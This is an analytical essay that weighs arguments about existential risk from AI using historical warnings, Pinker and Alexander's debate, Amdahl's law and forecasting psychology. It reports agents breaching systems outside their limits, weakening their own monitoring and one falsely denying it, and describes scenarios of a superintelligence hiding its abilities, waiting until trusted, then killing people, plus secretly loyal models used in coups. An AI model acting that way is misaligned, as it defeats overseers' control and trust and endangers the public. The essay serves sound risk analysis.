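In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, which was unusual at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse, so it released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion.

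The account of the harm was fairly complete for a warning of this kind. OpenAI said how the model could do harm, by deceiving people with plausible text that was inexpensive to produce, and identified likely users such as spammers and propagandists. It did not know how many of them would want the model or whether readers would believe the text. It was not warning of a catastrophe. It called the decision an experiment in responsible publication and released larger versions in May and August while researchers studied them.

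In November 2019 OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version already available scored 6.72, so withholding the full model was giving the public very little extra protection. Two graduate students had also trained a model of the same size in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

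OpenAI overestimated what people would do with GPT-2 in its first nine months, and many people have since told the story as a joke about a company that thought its harmless chatbot was too dangerous to release. But OpenAI had correctly identified one way people would use later models. In May 2024 it reported stopping five covert influence campaigns that were using its models to write and translate posts, though it found no sign that the models had helped the campaigns reach many more people.

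Tests confirmed that GPT-2 could write persuasive text, but the search for misuse found almost none. A company that knows what its model can do therefore still needs evidence about who will use it and how well people will resist. The case is weak evidence about superintelligence, because GPT-2 could not act on its own and the worst harm OpenAI predicted would not have killed most people.

### Iraq before 2003

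The US and British governments feared that Saddam Hussein's Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying again to build a nuclear one. They had some reason to be suspicious. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found that its nuclear programme was far more advanced than Western intelligence agencies had realised, and the agencies did not want to underestimate it again.

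Much of the case rested on dual-use technology, which here meant equipment with both conventional and nuclear uses. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed it wanted for centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium-235. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to that purpose but well suited to ordinary artillery rockets, which Iraq was known to make. The CIA also pointed to purchases of magnets and machine tools, which many factories use.

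The US and British governments gave detailed warnings about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the United Nations Security Council drawings of lorries that Iraq was supposedly using as mobile germ-weapon laboratories. The drawings were based mainly on the account of an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. On 7 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that the aluminium tubes it had tried to buy were probably for rockets. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded less than two weeks later.

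After the invasion, a large American-led team searched Iraq. It reported in 2004 that the country had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, although Saddam had hoped to restart some of the work if sanctions ended. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

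A short calculation shows why the purchases were such poor evidence. The effect of any piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the suspicion is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(purchase if there is a programme) / P(purchase if there is none)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that Iraq has a nuclear programme. Suppose also that a country with such a programme would have a 90% chance of buying the tubes, and a country only making rockets would have a 60% chance. The purchase then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the chance of a nuclear programme to 39%. An analyst who considers only how well the tubes fit a nuclear programme will put it much higher. Purchases of magnets and machine tools add little evidence if an ordinary factory would also buy them.

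The commission found that analysts had also explained the lack of direct evidence by assuming that Iraq was good at hiding things. Iraq did have a history of concealment, so the assumption had some basis. But inspectors would also find nothing if Iraq had no weapons programme. If suspicious purchases and empty warehouses both count as signs of a programme, the theory that one exists becomes impossible to refute.

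Some arguments about AI carry the same danger. If a superintelligence would hide its abilities, as MIRI expects, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety, but it could never be evidence of a plot. However, AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to infer this from their purchases, and outsiders can test many of their systems. Iraq is a better warning about inferring what a rival is doing. If a company sees a competitor or a foreign government buying huge numbers of chips, the buyer could be training a dangerous model or running a popular chatbot.

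The Allied physicists had made a similar mistake about Germany's uranium purchases. In Iraq the response was a war, which began before inspectors had finished their work. Supporters of the invasion argued that waiting for proof could mean waiting for a nuclear explosion, which is a strong form of precautionary reasoning. Anyone who defends precaution on the grounds that false alarms do little harm has to account for the Iraq war.

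### A count of alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency published two volumes of historical case studies, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. Case studies like these cannot show how often warnings turn out to be wrong. The first volume contained only cases in which people had received a warning and failed to act. In one of them, British factory inspectors reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, a century before Britain banned the material completely. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of governments taking precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none that they thought suitable.

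The second volume filled this gap with Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts, collecting 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government overreacted to an environmental or health risk. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had taken action, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence had shown with high confidence (at least 67%) that the suspected risk did not exist.

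Only four cases passed.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

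In these four cases, people were wrong for quite different reasons. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats does not appear to operate in humans. A better understanding of the mechanism removed the fear, as it did with the fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The US authorities also delayed approving food irradiation, which kills germs, after early experiments seemed to show that it harmed animals. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture got farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a leaf disease to destroy much of the harvest. The disease came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

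The swine flu alarm of 1976 was the most serious. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and its appearance fitted three popular theories about when epidemics recur. President Ford's experts voted unanimously for vaccinating the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to be causing a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the disease and six deaths.

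Everyone involved knew how influenza spreads and kills. They were wrong only about whether this strain would return, so a warning can be a false alarm even when the mechanism of harm is well understood.

The decision may still have been reasonable. Hansen and Tickner's figures suggest that the programme cost about $225 million, including the lawsuits that followed, while the 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion and about 33,000 lives. The programme was worth its financial cost if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 6% and vaccination would have prevented it completely. If vaccination would have prevented only half the losses, the threshold was about 12%. One member of the vaccine committee suggested a better option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others feared that distribution would then take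 too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that people worry too much about false alarms. Their study suggests that many famous examples of overreaction were not overreactions, but it cannot show that only 4 in every 88 warnings are wrong, because their definition of a false alarm concerns regulation. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents into refusing the vaccine, but it isn't counted among the four because no regulator withdrew the vaccine.

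The 32 unsettled cases matter even more. Without them, Hansen and Tickner have 28 real risks and four false alarms, so one in eight warnings was false. If every unsettled case proves harmless, the share rises to 36 in 64, or more than half.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, makes the opposite objection to an earlier version of the study, arguing that some of the 28 "real" risks may not be real. He says the researchers classified risks as real on weak grounds, such as by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He thinks this could explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that another team might classify some cases differently, and they published their full list so that others could try.

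### Why the known cases are a biased sample

People with a point to make chose most of these cases. Hansen and Tickner took most of their 88 from a few books and articles, several of which attacked health scares or environmental regulation. The list includes global warming and damage to the ozone layer, both real. The first volume of *Late Lessons* has the opposite bias, since its editors chose disasters that an earlier response could have reduced. Because of how the cases were selected, counting them in either collection is a poor guide to how often warnings are right. The five cases above have the same limitation, because they are well known and illustrate particular problems.

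Successful precautions can also look like false alarms. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites in cured meat can form chemicals that cause cancer. US officials did not ban nitrites, because they prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning, but required producers to use less and to add ingredients that block the reaction. Residual nitrite levels fell by about four-fifths over the next 20 years. Two critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times, but the danger may have seemed small to them partly because the precautions had reduced it.

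Successful precautions can make the historical record of warnings very misleading. Suppose half of all warnings are correct, and precautions prevent the harm in four out of five of those cases. Out of 100 warnings, only 10 lead to visible harm. The other 90 look like false alarms, but 40 of them were correct. A historian can sometimes identify the correct ones if people later remove the precautions, as they did with recombinant DNA, or if some places never adopt them. Neither method helps much with a danger that could kill everyone the first time it occurs.

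People also forget fears that came to nothing, which makes past warnings seem more reliable than they were. Historians rarely write about an alarm that lasted a week, and the inventors who offered death rays to the British government are now a minor detail in Szilard's story. People may also have forgotten some true warnings, if the harm was slow or nobody connected it with its cause, but after a disaster someone usually looks for the person who predicted it.

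Every past prediction that humanity was about to end has been wrong, but nobody would have survived to record a correct one, so the record would look the same however dangerous the past had been. These failures are a good reason to distrust prophets who use the same methods, but they are a poor way to measure the risk from a new technology.

### What base rate the record supports

The closest thing to a base rate comes from the sociologist Allan Mazur, whose work is the subject of Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Mazur studied 31 public controversies about health risks from technology between 1948 and 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had already collected the cases, so Mazur could not choose them to suit his conclusion. Mazur judged the warnings about a generation later, when scientists knew much more, and found that 18 were valid and 13 were not.

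That is a success rate of 58%. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample of the period's controversies, that result would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 41% to 74%. The sample was not random, because Lawless collected warnings that had already become prominent, and most public fears never do.

Mazur also looked for features that distinguished the true warnings. Those that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or campaigners. Isolated warnings were right more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of similar fears. The amount of publicity made no difference. By these standards, the attention that Coxon and Hubinger received in September 2026 is no evidence either way about whether they are right, and their giving personal opinions rather than reporting research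 counts slightly against them. But Mazur notes that Rachel Carson, whose 1962 book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, fitted the pattern poorly. She was writing as a journalist at a time of several other health scares.

Mazur's figure is a reasonable ground for not dismissing a public warning merely because most warnings are supposedly false, and for not accepting one merely because experts supposedly ignored the truth in the past. It is not a probability of extinction from superintelligence. His cases involved things like food additives and drugs, which scientists could test on animals or study in people already exposed to them. He counted a warning as valid if the product harmed some people's health, a far lower standard than the death of everyone. Applying the 58% to AI, or treating 4 in 88 as the chance that the fear of AI is a false alarm, would rely on the kind of loose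 reference class that Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

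## Whether concentrated intelligence becomes power to do harm

The capability argument depends on a superintelligence being able to act in the world, not just think. Proponents expect that a system far better than humans at everything would find some way to get power. Critics think the lack of a specified mechanism matters most at this step.

People usually argue that intelligence brings power by pointing to what humans have done with theirs. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), gives the examples of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, a huge open pit in Utah. No other species could have made them, and he thinks this is because people can plan, learn, communicate and cooperate so well. But he adds that people also rely on the culture and technology they inherit, so an equally clever person born 30,000 years ago could not have built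 the mine.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, who also objects to long chains of assumptions about AI, argued over this with the blogger Scott Alexander through the autumn of 2026. Alexander challenged him to a public debate on 20 September. Pinker declined six days later, calling such debates a spectator sport, and wrote an open letter instead.

Pinker thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity, which they extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally something omniscient. He regards any intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others", and thinks its knowledge of the world has to come from observation and experiment. He had explained this more fully in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published with a reply as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). The essay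 defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, a basketball strategy can be clever under professional rules and stupid under college rules, and it is stupid under either if the team is trying to lose. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will build better and better gadgets but never an all-powerful mind. He accepted that IQ tests measure something real, but compared it to horsepower, a meaningful figure that doesn't explain how a car moves.

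Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument does not depend on such philosophical questions. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that models will at some point pass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually but has seen no good reason to think it will do so just short of human ability. He also notes that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making the blunders critics had found in GPT-3, such as failing to work out how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one to two. GPT-4 got this right, and an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids.

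Alexander thinks the idea of a general level of intelligence is sound because abilities tend to go together. Psychologists have found a common factor behind the mental abilities of rats and other animals, as they have in people. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

Pinker's forecasts were clearly wrong. If abilities are correlated, a company that trains a model to write better code may also unintentionally make it better at planning or persuasion, which matters for safety. But Alexander's answer doesn't refute a large part of Pinker's claim. Someone who knows that GPT-9 will be cleverer than GPT-6 still doesn't know how much it could achieve before it had to stop and run an experiment.

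The lack of a known ceiling is also weak evidence by itself, because the ceiling could still be only slightly above human ability. Carlsmith gives a better reason to expect a high ceiling. The number of cells in a brain, its energy supply and the speed of its signals all limit human thought, and a computer need not share those limits.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about speed and scale. Someone could agree with Alexander that AI will surpass people at almost everything and still doubt that it would transform the world soon afterwards. A slower change would give people more time to react and defend themselves.

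### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted in 2022 that he had no definition of superintelligence, so he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson added AI versions of John von Neumann and other geniuses, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. He thought the original humans would soon have little left to do in science except understand the results and put them into practice.

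Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas. In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein said that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker argued that thinking faster would only have led him to say so sooner. Pinker also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster would hardly help. In what seems a fair answer, Aaronson objected that his example already included Einstein's talent for finding the right theory and then added speed.

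Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer. Particle accelerators and clinical trials produce data at their own pace, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Computer engineers use a formula for this kind of limit, known as Amdahl's law. Suppose that thinking takes a fraction f of the time a project needs, and that an AI does the thinking s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

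S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking is half the work and the AI thinks a thousand times faster, the project takes about half as long. Even faster thinking can't cut the time below half. If thinking is 90% of the work, the project goes about ten times faster, and at 99% it goes about 91 times faster.

The formula assumes that the number of experiments stays the same. A better scientist chooses experiments more carefully and needs fewer of them, and an AI that controlled many laboratories could run experiments at the same time. Even so, anyone who expects a superintelligence to produce new technology within days has to explain how it would get the data.

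The time that experiments take protects people more against some routes to harm than others. A new disease has to work in living bodies, which take time to fall ill. Software is much quicker to experiment on, because a program can test an idea on a copy of another program in seconds. An AI that got control of existing weapons would need very little new science.

### Pinker's answer in November

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) replied to Alexander's letter on 23 November. He opened with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write. In it, a superintelligence waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way, and sends drones after the survivors.

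Hollis Robbins (2026) summed up the dispute in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. In this account, Pinker again called intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and dismissed Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". Pinker also argued that AI's reliance on chips that people make and electricity that people generate is insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander believes people will hand over the power.

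Today, AI's dependence on people gives them good protection against being killed by it. Chip factories need thousands of skilled workers and suppliers in many countries, and an AI that killed these people would soon stop running. RAND's researchers similarly said that an AI trying to cause human extinction must be able to keep operating after society has collapsed. But the AI in Alexander's scenario waits to attack until it has its own factories and power supply. An AI could also gain a great deal of control over people while it still needed them, as rulers have always done.

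This part of the argument is unusually easy to check, because anyone can count the power stations, mines and chip factories that run without human staff. If the number stays near zero, the safeguard Pinker describes still holds, whatever the models can do.

### Capability and power in "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also object to probabilities of extinction, argued more broadly against the step from intelligence to power in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will change society over decades, and that people can and should keep control of it as a tool. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

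In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the usual idea of superintelligence confuses capability (how well a system performs tasks) with power (how much it can change the world around it). They argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. People have about the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors but vastly more power. If they are right, people can use AI to increase their own power, and they can limit an AI's power by deciding which tools it may use. The methods they favour include giving a system only the access it needs for its job and installing automatic cut-offs.

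In slides for a talk on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave different reasons why people fall short at different tasks. In chess they can't compute enough, so a machine that computes more will beat them, but he argues that most tasks aren't like chess. In writing, the limits are intrinsic to the task. In medical research, people are limited by what nobody yet knows, which is close to Pinker's point about experiments.

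He and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their view would be much weaker if this prediction failed, because RAND thought persuasion was one of the abilities an AI would need to cause extinction. Critics have asked MIRI to make testable claims of this kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the effects of AI will come slowly. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they reorganised their factories around them. According to early figures in Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

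*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually, it does not follow that AI resembles earlier technologies or that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. This is a good objection. Slow adoption limits what an AI can do through its customers, but a system that broke into other people's computers would not have to wait for them to adopt it.

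The philosopher Nick Bostrom had tried to connect capability with power by listing six "superpowers" that would help a superintelligence to advance quickly. They are improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate given by

rate of growth = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. Suppose the AI does the work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises at the same rate as intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate, and if it rises faster, growth slows. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that a goal of becoming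 more intelligent is therefore not enough for an explosion, because the difficulty of the tasks limits how fast any system can improve. That difficulty may differ across the six superpowers. An AI might improve quickly at hacking but face delays at every step of building a factory.

### Chess with a piece missing

Chess players have long evened up games by starting the stronger player without a pawn or a piece. These odds matches are a rare case where someone has measured how far skill can make up for a lack of resources.

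In 2007 the chess program Rybka started every game a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and won the match 5½–2½. In 2016 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, by 2½–1½ while giving him a different small handicap in each game. But when Komodo started each game without a knight against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon in 2020, it lost 5–1.

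If Komodo was about 1,000 rating points stronger than Smerdon, the Elo formula gives it an expected score of 99.7% from an equal start. It scored 17% when it played without a knight. Six games are a small sample, but in them Komodo's much greater skill did not make up for the missing piece.

Developers have since trained a version of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play without a knight, and it has beaten many grandmasters in fast games. An ordinary engine chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, so in a lost position it is poor at picking moves that would cause a person trouble. The special version is much better at reaching positions in which people make mistakes. People do better against it when they have longer to think.

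Smerdon's win counts against the claim that enough intelligence can overcome any disadvantage. But the present system's loss from a bad position is a weak reason to feel safe, because the next system did much better from the same position. People also did better at slower speeds, which is some evidence that delays, such as a waiting period before an AI may make a large payment, would favour the weaker side.

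An AI might start at a much greater disadvantage than a chess player who is missing a knight. But unlike a chess player, who can't gain extra pieces before the game starts, it might spend years acquiring money and allies before anyone knew there was a contest.

### More code, but not many more programs

Evidence from ordinary work fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account quite well. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

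If programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and released software 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies, roughly, that writing code had been about 36% of the work. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. This calculation is an illustration, not a finding of the study, and the 2.8 figure reflects the largest increase in activity (180%), not the average. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and agree to release it, and customers have to want it.

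The study is good evidence that a gain in capability at one task can produce a proportionally much smaller gain in results. It is weaker evidence about harm. Companies keep some slow steps to avoid mistakes, but an attacker doesn't need to satisfy customers or get a manager's approval. The slow steps may also get faster as AI takes over more of them. In addition, the figures describe programmers using AI tools, not AI systems working alone.

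### Hacking

In computer security, new capability has had practical effects more quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software before others had a similar model.

An AI company that calls its own product dangerous is also advertising it, so outside checks are important. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic's alarm was partly justified, but a seven-month lead is much smaller than the gap between Stockfish and a human player.

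By mid-November 2026, the year's count of recorded software vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

Although the share of flaws that attackers use stayed steady, these figures imply that the number they use roughly doubled, because the total number of flaws did. At 1.4%, attackers use about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of the fewer than 50,000 flaws in 2025. The number could rise further if attackers later start using older flaws.

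These counts don't show how much damage anyone suffered, or how many of the attacks involved AI. Part of the increase is good news, because defenders find many flaws in order to repair them. The evidence supports the premise that an AI could act on the world at scale, at least through computers. It gives little support to the further claim that such attacks could kill millions of people. To support that claim, someone would have to show how computer failures would lead to those deaths.

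### Agents outside their limits

The incidents of 2026 went further than tests of hacking skill because nobody had told the agents to attack the systems they entered. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Besides the July break-in at Hugging Face, in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

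In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Zack Korman (2026) argues that the Medicare breach shows the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse. None of the known incidents required a superintelligence, and companies could have prevented some of the harm by giving agents less access and watching them more closely.

A mundane failure can still be evidence about the capability argument. The argument's third premise is that an AI will have the means to act, and the usual objection is that people can contain it. In these cases, agents got out of environments that professionals had built to hold them. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI also described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring, and one agent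 then falsely denied doing so. The 2026 incidents are a reason to trust containment and monitoring less.

The incidents are poor evidence that an AI would want to harm people. OpenAI said the tampering with monitoring could be harmless over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. The incidents also don't show that people would be unable to recover control, since the companies found and reported these cases. Australia didn't hear about the Medicare breach for three months, partly because of a failure of human communication, but a delay that long would matter a great deal if an agent were doing serious damage.

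### Whether many copies add up

Amodei's country of geniuses depends on millions of AI copies working well together, and an incident involving one agent is little evidence of whether they would. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that can employ both people and machines, treats competence and coordination as separate abilities. In this model, an AI is "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive field. It is "supercooperative" if the average output per copy in an all-AI firm grows without limit as the firm gets bigger.

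An AI's intelligence and its copies' ability to work together are separate qualities. Ten thousand brilliant copies that duplicated one another's work might achieve little more than a hundred. Less brilliant copies could be far more powerful if each new one made the rest more productive. The model doesn't require the copies to coordinate better than the best human teams. A company could test how well copies work together by giving the same large project to groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand, and measuring how much each group got done. The results would be more useful for judging concentrated intelligence than another test of a single copy.

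### Power for the people who own the AI

An AI's owners may already have the money, legal authority or weapons that the AI lacks. So if the danger is a person using AI to take control of a country, there is much less reason to doubt that intelligence would become power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation, which has long been an obstacle to seizing power. The leaders of the August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader might need very few people to cooperate.

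Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials with AI that obeys only the head of state. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which would remain when governments and armies started using them. A small group could also keep the best systems to itself and gain an advantage in planning, hacking or weapons design.

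Anyone assessing this danger can study real cases. Political scientists have recorded nearly 500 attempted coups since 1950, about half of them successful. Most took place in countries with weak institutions, so the success rate is a poor guide to the United States, but the cases show that people often want to seize power and how they go about it. MIRI has no comparable evidence about the aims of a superintelligence. We can still only speculate about how soon AI could replace so many soldiers and officials that their refusal to cooperate would no longer matter. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account that would take decades, though a determined ruler might replace them faster than a market would.

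Some dictatorships have killed millions of people, but many have not, so a successful coup is not necessarily a catastrophe in that sense. However, resistance from officials, soldiers and the public has often limited what dictators could do, and a ruler with an AI workforce would have less resistance to fear.

This danger also complicates the choice of safeguards. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups and to let outsiders check models for secret loyalties. They also want more than one group to have access to the most powerful systems. Yet someone who fears a rogue superintelligence may prefer as few such systems as possible, in a few closely guarded laboratories. In a set of slides, Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate the power of companies and governments. The restriction of Mythos Preview was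 a small example. It kept a hacking tool away from criminals, but it also let one company decide which organisations could protect themselves with it. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards. The arrangement therefore lasted only about two months, but it would be much harder to accept for a system that could decide the outcome of a war.

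## Whether more detail makes an assessment more accurate

People who want to show how an AI, or its owner, would cause mass death usually have to tell a story. Extra detail makes the story easier to check and often more convincing, but also less likely to come true.

### Stories and routes

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens)

Two events together are never more probable than one of them alone, because the probability of the second given the first is never more than 1. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI agent copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control. If it does, she gives the agent a 30% chance of staying hidden for a year. If it stays hidden, she gives it a 10% chance of getting a laboratory to make a dangerous virus, which would have a 20% chance of killing millions. The whole story has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 ×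 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.12%. If she adds that the laboratory is in Singapore, and one suitable laboratory in ten is there, the probability falls to 0.012%.

Naming the laboratory's city doesn't lower the chance of catastrophe, which is still at least 0.12%, because a virus from another laboratory would kill just as many people. Critics who multiply the probabilities of a scenario's details and get a tiny number have shown only that this particular scenario is unlikely.

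To estimate the chance of catastrophe, the forecaster has to combine the different routes to it. For independent routes that aren't equally likely, the earlier formula for the chance that at least one happens becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If three independent routes to catastrophe have probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 9.7%. But all three routes might require an AI to escape its developer's control. If an escape has a 10% chance of happening, and the routes then have independent chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, each route is as likely as before, but the chance that at least one occurs falls to 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8), or 7.2%.

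The total can't pass 10%, no matter how many routes she adds that need the same escape. A long list of routes therefore only weakly supports a high estimate, unless its compiler can show that most of them don't depend on the same event.

### How people judge detailed events

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, according to their 1983 paper. A suspension with an invasion is less likely than a suspension with or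 without one, but the invasion gave the forecasters a reason to expect a suspension.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them could notice the contradiction. Readers of AI scenarios also usually see only one story, with no plainer version to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made this kind of mistake less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure, compared with 25% when the questions asked how many men out of 100.

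People judging a list of possible causes can make the opposite error and underestimate the causes it leaves out. In an experiment published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and one for all other problems. People who saw it put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Judging by the first group's answers, they should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the missing causes.

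Some of this gap may come from how people sort faults. In 1988 Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued that people who can't find a branch for the ignition may count ignition faults under a remaining branch, such as the battery. They would then have remembered those faults. This is a reasonable objection to attributing the whole gap to forgetfulness, but an engineer who used such a tree to decide what to inspect could still be misled.

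Dividing a category into parts can also raise the total probability people give it. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. More than 90% of American deaths were natural, so dividing the categories made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

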